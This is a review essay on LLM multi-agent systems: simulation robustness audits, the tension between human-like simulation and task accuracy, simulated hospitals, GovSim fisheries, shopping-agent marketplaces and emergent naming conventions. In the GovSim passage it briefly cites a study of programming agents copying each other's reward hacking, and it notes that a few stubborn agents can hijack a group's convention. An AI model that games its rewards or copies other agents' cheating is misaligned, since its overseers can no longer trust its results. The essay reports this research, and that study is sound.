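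Ye and colleagues described a strategic agent that wants to maximise its own payoff. They wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table without changing its meaning, and ran each condition 30 times. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, agents given the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents given the paragraph.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, an October follow-up by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), gives the underlying cooperation rates as 98.2% with personas written as a paragraph and 23.0% with personas written as a list. A researcher would therefore report almost universal cooperation or low cooperation depending on how they formatted the personas.

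The agents also played against four simple programs, one of which always cooperated. Against that program, GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than those with the paragraph. Defecting against it earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so this is the largest difference possible. The agents with the table must have defected in practically every round, and those with the paragraph in practically none.

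In the October study, Ye and colleagues compared the effect of the format in the two settings:

A = S(two agents) − S(fixed programs)

S is the size of the change in the cooperation rate, in either direction, when the paragraph becomes a bullet list. For the fixed programs, S is averaged over all four. For GPT-5.2, S was 27.1 points against the programs and 75.2 points between two agents, so A, the difference between the two, was 48.1 points.

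| Model | Effect of the format between two agents (May) | A (October) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points | +48.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 77 points | +46.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 36 points | +28.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | About 1 point | −8.8 |

For three of the four models, the format had a much larger effect when agents interacted, perhaps because one agent's defection gives the other a reason to defect in the next round. Because of this micro-to-macro gap, a researcher who tested the agents one at a time would have badly underestimated how much the format would affect their interactions.

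Changing from a paragraph to a list hardly affected DeepSeek V3.2's responses, although in October its largest difference between any two of the three formats was 7.7 points. Its consistency between those two formats doesn't make it a better model of people, because an agent can give the same unrealistic response to every version of a prompt. Ye and colleagues say that a comparison with human behaviour has to be made separately.

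Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the two moves as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other player raised cooperation. In October, the largest effect of such framing on GPT-5.2 was 19.3 points. Changing the format of the game history shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points.

### An echo chamber with adjustable settings

The second experiment in the May study was less tightly controlled. In it, 100 agents spent 15 rounds on a social network. Each agent had a fixed opinion on whether governments should regulate advanced AI, on a five-point scale from strongly against to strongly in favour. In each round, an agent had a 30% chance of being active. Active agents saw up to five recent posts from their neighbours and could post, repost, reply or do nothing.

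Ye and colleagues used two measures of an echo chamber. One is the share of reposts and replies that stay within an opinion group. The other, stance assortativity, compares that share with what chance would produce. It is 0 if agents ignore each other's opinions and 1 if they interact only with their own group. The researchers then changed one setting at a time:

- **Who is connected to whom.** They compared three starting networks in which neighbours' opinions were slightly, moderately or more strongly alike. Final assortativity was 0.142, 0.247 and 0.287, and the share of interactions within a group was 46.2%, 54.2% and 53.8%.
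- **Who has the most connections.** With supporters of regulation in the best-connected positions, 75.9% of interactions stayed within a group. With opponents there, 69.0% did.
- **How many posts an agent sees.** Raising the number from five to ten increased assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277.
- **How often agents are active and how much they remember.** Neither had a significant effect.

The first two settings are real features of social networks, so a simulation's results should change with them. Ye and colleagues treat 50% as the line between mostly cross-group and mostly within-group interaction, and conclude that the claim "an echo chamber forms" holds only for some networks. That line is debatable, because even the network below it had an assortativity above 0, meaning its agents interacted with their own group more than chance would predict.

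The October study also tests an arbitrary change, rewriting the personas from bullet points into prose. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in both formats 99.7% of the time, but replied to or reposted the same agent only 55.1% of the time. Assortativity ended 0.194 lower with prose, while the difference between the least and most like-minded starting networks in the May study was 0.145. The layout of the personas therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the structure of the society, which is a serious problem for studying that structure.

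The two studies also disagree, which shows that the results of a robustness test can themselves fail to repeat. In May, the number of posts mattered for GPT-5.2, but how often agents were active did not. In October, it was the other way round. The October study used a stricter statistical method, which could explain why one effect disappeared but not why another appeared.

### What a robustness audit covers

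Ye and colleagues turned their experience into a checklist called TRAILS, which distinguishes two kinds of change. A representation-level change alters only how the prompt presents the simulated world. Examples include turning a paragraph into a list, reordering the instructions, renaming the agents, and changing the form in which agents see their history.

A design-level change alters the simulation itself. TRAILS sorts these changes into three levels:

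- **Micro**, the individual agent: which language model it uses, its persona, its memory, and how it forms beliefs.
- **Meso**, the interaction between agents: who acts when, what they can see and do, and how the researchers apply an intervention.
- **Macro**, the whole system: the network, the recommendation rules, and the size and composition of the population.

Before she sees the results, the researcher should state her claim and decide which changes to the simulation ought to affect it, since almost any awkward result can look like an interesting limit afterwards. If an echo chamber forms only in networks of like-minded people, she can keep the claim and limit it to such networks, but if it forms only when personas are written in bullet points, she has learned something about her prompt.

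Researchers cannot test every version of a simulation. Suppose a researcher wants to vary four design choices with three options each, on four models, with 30 runs per condition. Testing every combination takes 3⁴ × 4 × 30 = 9,720 runs. Changing one choice at a time takes nine conditions per model, or 1,080 runs in total. At $400 a run, the cost of the 1,000-agent simulation calculated earlier, this smaller test would still cost $432,000, and it would miss any choice that matters only in combination with another.

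Ye and colleagues respond to the complaint about cost by suggesting that the scope of the audit depend on the claim. They advise researchers to start with the choices closest to the mechanism they want to study, try several alternatives for each, and test more than one model family before making claims about "LLM agents" in general. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a researcher who tested only DeepSeek V3.2 might have concluded that the persona's format was harmless.

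### Exploratory, mechanism and policy claims

Ye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim: exploratory claims that something could happen, mechanism claims about why it happens, and policy claims about what an intervention would do. They ask for more robustness at each step because the harm from a mistake grows, from a follow-up study wasted on a bad hypothesis to a bad policy that affects people who never took part in the research. They also ask for more robustness when the subject is sensitive, such as public health, or when few rules constrain the agents.

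Their standards concern robustness. Combining them with the other tests gives roughly the following requirements:

| Claim | Example | What the simulation must show |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | News of a party can spread by word of mouth | The result recurs in repeated runs, with reworded prompts and on another model |
| Mechanism | Households' caution produces the Phillips curve | In addition, the result survives changes to memory, timing and environment; it weakens when the researcher removes the mechanism; the agents' decisions match those of real people; and rival mechanisms fit worse |
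| Policy | Messages from opponents will make people more moderate | In addition, the simulation has predicted the size of real interventions' effects, on similar people and in similar circumstances |

An exploratory claim does not need to match human data, because its purpose is to find something worth testing on people. But one striking run is not enough, since the result may depend on an incidental detail of the setup. If news spreads among the agents only when their personas are written as paragraphs, for example, there is little reason to look for the effect in a real town.

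Support for a claim about a mechanism comes mainly from comparing the agents' individual decisions with those of real people. For EconAgent, that means checking the simulated households' caution against data on how real families adjust their spending. A version whose households follow a simple rule of caution would also be worth running, because if it produced the same curve, the language model would have added nothing to the explanation.

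Taillandier and colleagues are stricter. They would allow causal claims only from simulations that confine the language model to a limited part of a conventional agent-based model, and they think current methods can't support precise forecasts. Ye and colleagues would give more weight to any claim that survives their audit, though still less than to evidence from people. Accurate predictions of many experiments count against a complete ban on forecasting, but the participants in those experiments answered surveys separately and did not influence each other.

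Policy claims depend on the size of an effect as well as its direction. Suppose a health department will pay for a text-message campaign only if it raises vaccination by at least 4 percentage points. A simulation compares three messages, ranks them correctly and predicts a rise of 6 points for the best one. If the simulation doubles effects, as GPT-4 did in the survey experiments, the real rise will be 3 points, which is below the threshold. The department could find this out by testing the best message in a few towns, and the simulation would have saved it the expense of testing the other two.

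## What analytical insight and practical performance cost each other

People make mistakes that a simulation should reproduce and a task system should avoid, so improving a system for one purpose can make it worse for the other. Writing the two objectives as formulas makes the conflict easier to measure.

The designer of a task-execution system looks for the design d with the highest value of

V(d) − λ × K(d)

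Here V is the expected value of the result, K is the number of tokens used, and λ is the price of a token. The designer of a simulation looks for the design with the lowest value of

D(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P(y) is the share of people who show behavior y, and Q(y) is the share of agents that do. D, the total variation distance, is 0 if the shares are identical for every behavior and 1 if people and agents have no behavior in common.

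A simulation must also let a researcher who changes one thing tell whether that change caused a difference in the results. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* makes a similar demand and argues that developers instead mostly optimise agents to sound plausible. The simulation objective rewards agents for resembling people but not for being right, and the reverse is true of the task objective.

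### A question about savings accounts

Suppose a bank's fee table makes it hard to see which of two savings accounts pays more. Account A pays more, but only 60% of people choose it, and 40% choose B. A customer wants an agent that chooses A, while a regulator wants to simulate the public to find out whether a clearer table would help. Suppose it would raise the share who choose A to 75%.

| System | Chooses A now | Distance from people now | Chooses A with the clearer table | Apparent effect |
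|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | | 75% | +15 points |
| Agent that always chooses A | 100% | 0.40 | 100% | 0 |
| One faithful agent | 60% | 0 | 75% | +15 points |
| Majority vote of five faithful agents | 68% | 0.08 | 90% | +21 points |

The agent that always chooses A is perfect for the customer but useless to the regulator, because it makes the old table look as good as the new one. The simulated crowds that all knew the melting point of aluminium had the same fault.

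A faithful agent chooses as people do, so it gives the regulator the right answer and the customer the wrong account 40% of the time. The customer can do better by asking five such agents and taking a vote:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

The vote's distance from people is only 0.08, but it reduces five answers to one. In 91% of such groups, at least one agent disagrees with the rest, and the output doesn't show this. The vote also overstates the benefit of the clearer table by more than 40%, because a small improvement in each agent's choices produces a larger one in the majority's.

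### Variety is useful until the vote

As in a debate, the gain from voting depends on agents making independent mistakes. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) restates Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward certainty as voters are added. With 25 faithful agents, the customer would get the right account 85% of the time.

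Language models are rarely that independent. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested three models (Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek) on trading signals, where each was right about 60% of the time. A majority of three independent models would have been right 64.9% of the time, but the actual majority managed 59.9%. The correlation ρ between their errors was 0.96. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where k is the number of voters:

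k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03

So the second and third models added almost nothing.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a less extreme case. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and in two similar tests the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A panel could still be a reasonable choice because a user would not know beforehand which judge was best. But adding a tenth similar model would hardly improve it.

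Repeated answers from a single model can also share the same errors. If a model always gets the same 40 of 100 questions wrong, voting over any number of its answers still scores 60. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule that voting can only fix questions where the correct answer is already the most common one.

Task systems therefore need variety among their agents too, and they lose accuracy when the agents are too alike. But a task system only needs the variety to reach one answer, while a simulation has to preserve it in the results.

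Simulations often lack human variety from the start. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's guesses clustered at 33, 50 and 66, as people's did, but it chose the numbers in between far less often than people did. The paper also reviews 21 simulation studies. Fourteen compared their results with human data, and all fourteen checked the average, but only nine checked how widely the answers varied. Most of those nine found less variety in the simulations than among people. A researcher who checks only averages could miss this fault.

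### Training models to be right

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it, for example with instruction tuning, to make it a better assistant. Post-training is a plausible cause of the lost variety, because a model trained to give the best answer is less likely to give the second most popular one.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested this with questions from 20 datasets of human answers, ranging from political surveys to risky choices. The benchmark compares a model's predicted distribution Q with the human distribution P and a uniform distribution U, in which every answer is equally common:

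S = 100 × (1 − D(P, Q) ÷ D(P, U))

A perfect match scores 100, and a model no better than the uniform distribution scores 0. In the savings example, D(P, U) is 0.1, so the agent that always chooses A would score −300 and the vote of five would score 17. (To avoid such extreme scores on nearly even questions, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset.)

The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten scored below 0. Larger models generally did better. Longer reasoning made little difference. Claude's score fell to 39.46 with a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens, and o4-mini's rose from 27.77 to 28.99 with more reasoning effort. These models are old, but *OmniSimulator* (2026) also found little or no consistent benefit when Qwen models reasoned before predicting what a user would do.

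Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, and lowered it where they were most divided. The effect turned negative at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, where 0 means that everyone gives the same answer and 1 means an even split. For a question with two answers, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. The savings question has an entropy of 0.97, well inside the range where tuning lowers the score.

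Tuning still helped on average across all questions. Hu and colleagues estimate that it directly added 6.46 points, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and subtracted 1.74 points by narrowing the range of answers.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more negative conclusion. The study collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to what the person did next. Base models predicted people's behavior better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average loss was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family the loss from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models became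 more human-like with each generation.

The two studies asked the models to do different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues asked tuned models to state percentages, such as "A: 60%, B: 40%". Binz and colleagues measured how well a model directly predicted each person's next response. A model can correctly estimate that 40% of people choose the wrong account and still never choose it itself. A simulation designer could ask the model for percentages and have ordinary code draw each agent's choice at random with those probabilities. This would work for a choice between two accounts, but it is harder for an open conversation, which has no short list of possible replies.

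Training for correct answers doesn't always make models less human-like. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time while the others show red half the time. Players test the buttons and then say which is the odd one. People were right about 61% of the time, close to the best possible 67.8%. With longer reasoning, models used the evidence better and in a more human-like way. Because people play this game nearly optimally, a model that improves at it will tend to become more like them, whereas a model that improves in the savings example becomes less like them.

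Greater general ability also helps with some simulations more than others. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested base models of different sizes and found that most simulations of opinions and behaviour should improve as developers use more computation in training. But they expect no improvement on at least a third of the behavioural tasks, including some on risk aversion, where people's choices are known to be inconsistent. General ability accounted for 60% of the differences in how well models simulated Canadians, but only 6% for Pakistanis, whom the training data represent poorly.

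### A notebook that changes the outcome

Designers of task systems can improve results by prescribing the steps, as in ChatDev and in teams of programming agents with fixed assignments. But in a simulation, a prescribed step may itself produce the result the researcher hoped to discover.

*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Five agents negotiated a regulation, such as one deciding which electricity users lose power first in an emergency. They had up to 15 turns, and in each turn one agent could support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave. In 314 of 315 negotiations, the agents didn't agree and an authority decided instead.

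Andric then gave each agent a private notebook with five fields: its own concessions, the others' concessions, the state of the talks, an assessment of its opponents, and the open issues. With the notebook, 141 of 180 negotiations ended in agreement. The agents had to fill it in themselves. When the program supplied a ready-made summary of who had softened their position, the agents made only counterproposals, 225 in a row. Extra room to write, other kinds of notebook and free private thinking didn't produce agreements either.

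Gemini agents with the notebook agreed in 43 of 45 negotiations, while agents without it almost never agreed. The notebook is an obvious improvement if a company wants its agents to close deals, though Andric did not measure whether the deals were good. But it is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how often real parties would agree, because five lines in a prompt determine the answer. Neither setup matches real negotiations over US regulations, in which an agency brings the affected parties together. Those reach full consensus about a third of the time.

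The authority may have made stubbornness sensible, since holding out carried no penalty. To test this, Andric replaced the language models with simple written strategies. A strategy of conceding more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 negotiations, so agreement was readily achievable. Refusing every concession never led to agreement, and neither did conceding only after somebody else had.

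Unscripted behaviour was also misleading in another way. When DeepSeek V3.2 agents reasoned before each turn in the electricity scenario, they softened their positions in 93% of negotiations, and no two negotiations took the same course. A researcher who read a few transcripts would probably have thought them lifelike, but all 15 negotiations ended without agreement. Without a script, agents follow the model's default behaviour, which can be as unlike human behaviour as anything scripted.

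### Realism and explanation

Even agents that behaved exactly like people might not explain much. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, make this argument with a thought experiment about how new products spread. They start from the Bass model, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969:

f = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

F is the share of people who already have the product, and f is the share who adopt it in the next year. The number p measures the influence of advertising and q the influence of other people. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, 1% of people adopt in the first year. Once half of them have the product, 4.25% adopt in a year:

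(0.01 + 0.15 × 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.0425

A researcher can double q and see how the curve changes. The effect is easy to see because the model leaves out nearly everything about the people in it.

Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the formula with 100 LLM agents, including Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, who distrusts it. Each step of the model is a year, but a conversation takes minutes, so one chat between Novy and Stony has to represent a year of contact. Without instructions, they might talk about the weather, so the designer tells them to discuss the product and limits them to ten rounds. The agents also need a way to decide whether to adopt it. If the designer prompts Stony to adopt once enough friends have done so, the conversation doesn't affect his decision and the model is using the old rule again. Otherwise, he needs a memory of earlier years and a personality that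 keeps him distrustful but lets him change his mind eventually.

At the end of the simulation, the researcher has a curve and thousands of pages of dialogue. If the curve rises too fast, she has no parameter like q to reduce. She can only rewrite personas or memories and try again, without knowing which change mattered. Zeng and colleagues conclude that such agents are too detailed to explain a social pattern, yet too artificial to count as realistic. They recommend using the agents where the conversation itself matters, such as in training and role-play.

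The argument is convincing about the dialogue but too pessimistic about q. A researcher could show Stony situations where none of his ten friends has the product, then one, then two, and record how often he adopts it in 100 trials of each. From the results, she could estimate how strongly his friends influence him. But she would then be explaining the curve with a simple rule again, and the language model would only have supplied the data.

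A single agent, like a whole simulated network, can match people's behaviour for the wrong reasons. *What People Almost Did* (2026) gives the example of two teenagers who post nothing on social media. One wrote a post and deleted it for fear of being judged, and the other never thought of posting. A change to who can see posts might affect only the first. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) found a related problem in a test of sunscreen concepts. People's stated reasons helped predict their answers, but simulated reasons did not reliably show the same connection.

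Wu and colleagues consider Schelling's model the better example for social scientists because it explains segregation without reproducing any actual city. Adding one city's details would introduce more assumptions and make it harder to see which assumptions produced the result.

### One good answer or a thousand ordinary ones

The two purposes also require different uses of computation. The table uses the savings accounts example again to show how many independent answers from faithful agents each goal requires.

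| Goal | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Find the right account, if a program can check each answer | 1.7 on average |
| Find the right account 85% of the time by majority vote | 25 |
| Estimate the share of people who choose A to within 3 points | About 1,000 |
| Detect a rise from 60% to 75% | About 150 for each fee table |
| Detect a rise from 60% to 65% | About 1,470 for each fee table |

The last two rows assume the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the agents influence each other, a whole simulation run counts as only one answer, so reaching these numbers takes far more computation.

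A customer using a multi-agent system to complete a task can stop at the first correct answer and discard the others. But a researcher running a simulation would be cheating if she stopped at the first result she liked, because the discarded runs are part of the distribution she is trying to measure.

Andric's study needed about 1,150 negotiations, and roughly 600 of them were controls that tested rival explanations. Even when all 15 runs of one version ended without agreement, the true rate could have been as low as 80%. With n runs that all end the same way, the lower limit (at 95% confidence) is

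n ÷ (n + 3.84)

Pooling the 135 runs in which agents reasoned raised the limit to 97%, and reaching 99% would have taken 380 runs. A company that wanted one agreement would not have needed most of these runs.

Longer reasoning about each decision can often improve a task system, but SimBench suggests that it usually helps a simulation little. If a reasoned answer uses 5,000 tokens and a quick one uses 100, a researcher can generate 50 quick answers with the tokens needed for one reasoned answer. The quick answers are generally more useful for a simulation, unless the people being simulated would also think hard about the decision.

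### Which trade-offs are fundamental

The conflict is arguably exaggerated, since an accurate simulation is also a useful product. Peng and colleagues, who tested the digital twins, mention that Simile, a company that simulates human decisions, recently raised $100 million. But their own results suggest caution about how much such simulations can replace. In their studies, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error to expect from asking only ten people. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that calibrating with a few real answers can give unbiased estimates for a population, although the model still can't distinguish a 67-year-old woman who eats 800 calories a day from one who eats 2,200.

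A simulation can be useful without being accurate. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a study of policy experts in which a simulation that was only roughly realistic drew attention to an exit plan that wheelchair users might not be able to follow. The experts could check the plan themselves, so they didn't have to trust the agents.

Task systems can likewise provide insight if they keep good records. Cemri and colleagues drew on such records to classify failures. Analysing the records can also improve a system's results. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that examining the agents' reasoning gave better answers than counting their votes. But a task system's records mainly show how its agents behave, and they support conclusions about people only if somebody has shown that the agents resemble people in the relevant way.

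Training does not inherently make models less like humans. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model trained further on human choices in psychology experiments, and it predicted people's choices better than its base model did, even on tasks it had not seen. The loss of human likeness therefore comes from what developers currently train models to do. It remains a problem for anyone who simulates people with an ordinary assistant. Base models are a poor substitute because, as Andric notes, they rarely keep to the output format that an agent needs.

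Fixed workflows conflict with unscripted behaviour only in some cases. A simulated parliament should follow parliamentary procedure because the real one does, so scripting the procedure makes the simulation more accurate. Scripting becomes a problem when it determines the answer to the question under study, as Andric's notebook did. A designer can often avoid this by fixing the institution's rules and leaving the agents' decisions unscripted.

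The conflict between variety and accuracy remains, because no agent can choose A every time and also choose it 60% of the time. Better training can't change this, though it can make the agents match people more closely. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) describes the twins' lack of variety as partly correctable. A designer can get around the conflict by storing all five agents' answers for the regulator and giving the customer only the result of their vote. Even then, the five agents must be wrong as often as people are, so an agent that knows the right account would serve the customer better.

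The trade-off between realism and explanation also holds, but more narrowly than Zeng and colleagues suggest. A perfect copy of a society would be as hard to understand as the original, but a researcher could run it twice, once with the old fee table and once with the new one, and measure the difference. That would be enough for a regulator deciding whether to change the table. Explaining why the new table worked, or predicting whether it would also work for mortgages, would still require a simpler model that left out most of the society.

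## Systems that fit both classes or neither

A simulated hospital that trains doctor agents has to meet the objectives of both simulation and task execution, because the patients should be as vague and forgetful as real patients, but the doctors should make as few mistakes as possible. Other systems meet neither set of objectives. For example, when researchers have two CAMEL agents talk to each other to study language models, the agents don't imitate people or complete a job.

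It also helps to classify these systems by whom their agents represent. Here, an agent represents someone if its behaviour is supposed to match theirs. A shopping agent acts on its customer's behalf but doesn't represent the customer in this sense, because it doesn't have to shop as the customer would. Agents can represent people and their institutions, AI agents in use elsewhere, or no one.

Several projects study how AI agents themselves behave. In GovSim, the simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), agents share a limited resource. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market for shopping agents. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), agents play a naming game, in which they try to pick the same name as a partner. *Causal Evidence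 for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines whether programming agents copy each other's cheating.

| Whom the agents represent | The output is knowledge | The output is completed work |
|---|---|---|
| People | Smallville, EconAgent | Simulated patients that train a doctor agent |
| AI agents | GovSim, Magentic Marketplace, the naming game, Vaid's programming teams | Magentic Marketplace, if a developer uses it to train a shopping agent |
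| No one | | MetaGPT, TradingGPT |

One cell is empty because knowledge gained from watching agents is always about something the agents represent. If a researcher studies how MetaGPT's agents fail, those agents represent other software agents, so the study belongs in the middle row. An answer from a team of research agents counts as completed work because readers can check it against its sources without knowing how the agents behaved.

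### Simulated hospitals

In *Agent Hospital*, Junkai Li and colleagues (2024) simulated the whole process of treating illness, with language-model agents as patients, nurses and doctors. Their main goal was for a doctor agent to learn from its successes and failures. According to Tsinghua AIR, a research institute involved in the project, the doctor agent diagnosed nearly 10,000 virtual patients, which would take human doctors about two years. It then scored 93.06% on the respiratory questions in MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions.

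The exam is better evidence of learning than a score on more simulated patients would be, because it comes from outside the simulation. But exam questions state the relevant facts, which a doctor in a clinic has to get from the patient.

*OpenHospital* (Liu, Ding et al., 2026) describes a similar hospital with 38 doctors in 19 departments. Each patient knows its symptoms and history but not its diagnosis, and reveals information only when asked specific questions. Doctors can order tests and consult each other. After each case, they compare their diagnosis with the correct one and reflect on what to do differently. Over 22 batches of about 500 patients, diagnostic accuracy rose from 48.11% to 57.34%.

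The largest gain was in examination precision, which rose from 45.05% to 61.31%:

precision = ordered tests that were appropriate ÷ all ordered tests

This measure doesn't count necessary tests that a doctor leaves out. If a patient needs four tests and the doctor orders only one of them, precision is 100%. Some of the gain could therefore come from doctors ordering fewer tests.

All these gains occurred inside the simulation, where doctors and patients ran on the same model. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how accurate, relevant and in character the patients' answers were, but those ratings don't show whether real patients would answer the same way. If every simulated patient with heart disease reports chest pain when asked, the doctor could learn that one question is enough and then miss a real patient who calls the pain indigestion.

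*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, calls transferring skills from simulation to real clinics a critical challenge. One remedy it describes is to give simulated patients several illnesses at once and more varied personalities and social circumstances. The patients need to be realistic only in ways that affect what the doctor learns, such as being vague about their symptoms.

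Researchers can also use a simulated hospital to evaluate doctor agents. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) notes that this is useful where access to clinical data is limited, but that success in simulated cases doesn't establish clinical validity. Chen and colleagues put training and evaluation together in their third class, but the two belong in different columns of the table because training improves a doctor agent, while evaluation provides information about it.

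### Sharing a fishery

GovSim tests whether agents can preserve a resource that each of them would like to use. In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose their catches, which then become public, and discuss what to do. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit:

next month's stock = min(100, 2 × (stock − total catch))

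When the lake is full, the five agents can each take 10 tons a month forever, for a total of 50. If each tries to take 12, the stock falls to 80 tons and then to 40, and in the third month they try to take more fish than the lake holds.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on the lake and two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for 12 months in 53.3% of runs, and most models never did. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. Prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same also helped significantly. The models are all old now, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

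In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tried eight newer models in a harder version. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings don't cover them. Agents can also write laws as short Python programs, test them and vote on them. The program then enforces the laws.

When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of runs without laws and 75.0% of runs with them lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. The difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed everyone, the figures were 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. These results aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 53.3%, because agents in the original game could not starve.

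In the scarce version, agents often proposed laws to remove a member, which would have reduced demand for fish, but voted most of these laws down. Rehm then showed agents different versions of one such law. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the member who would have to leave, and 55% of the time when the removal was deferred until a later crisis.

A developer who wants AI agents to vote on shared rules can use this result even if no fishing village would vote that way. But the developer needs to know whether agents with other prompts would behave similarly. They might not, because the rate at which agents approved their own removal could rise from 2.5% to 91% when a single sentence was added.

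In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents with equal power kept a shared pool of money near its maximum, but the pool collapsed earlier and more often when power was unequal.

Piatti and colleagues also suggested that GovSim could help test theories of human psychology and economics. Its agents would then have to represent people, and researchers would need evidence that the agents fish as people do.

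### Shopping agents that take the first offer

In Magentic Marketplace, assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Assistants search for businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay. Bansal and colleagues score each purchase as follows:

utility = value × fit − price

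Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. For a meal that costs $12 on average, paying $10 at a suitable restaurant gives a utility of $14. If the customer also wanted parking and the restaurant has none, the utility is −$10.

Assistants chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of business, and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues warn that this preference could let businesses gain more from faster replies than from better products or prices.

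Accepting the first offer harms a customer only when a better one would have arrived later. There are signs of harm, however. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, total utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the extra results led assistants to contact less suitable businesses and accept their early offers.

An assistant is judged against the best available purchase, so the experiment doesn't need to show that human shoppers are equally impatient. Its validity depends on whether deployed assistants would make the same mistakes. Researchers have an advantage here over those who simulate people, because they can test the same model and harness that customers use.

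The market around the agents is harder to copy. Bansal and colleagues invented the customers and businesses, and the agents didn't learn from earlier purchases. A real restaurant that lost sales because it replied slowly would probably start replying faster, and its competitors might follow. The assistants can also change. A developer could add a line of code to make an assistant wait for three offers, and most of the models in the study have since been replaced. Results like these are therefore most useful as a list of faults to look for in current assistants.

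### How a group becomes biased when its members are not

In the naming game of Flint Ashery and colleagues, a program repeatedly pairs agents at random from a group of 24. Both agents in a pair pick a letter from the same list of ten, and each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five rounds, and its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a group. Even so, the groups agreed on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds.

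Flint Ashery and colleagues studied how a population of AI agents forms conventions, and they state that their agents are not stand-ins for human participants. They found that a group can have a preference that its members lack.

When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time in their first round, which is not significantly different from an even split. By the third round, this had risen to 56.3%, because agents that had failed with both options returned to M more readily than to Q. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. This gave M a small lead, which grew as more agents met partners who used it.

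A few stubborn agents can also overturn an established convention. With Llama 3, it took as few as 2% of the group, or one agent in 48, but with Llama 2 it could take 67%. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%. A network of agents would therefore be much easier to manipulate with some models than with others.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may be repeating what they learned in training. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out in their *Reply* (2025) that the models' answers assumed a single partner. If agents always repeated their first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree.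 Familiarity with the game also does not explain why a group of unbiased agents should prefer M.

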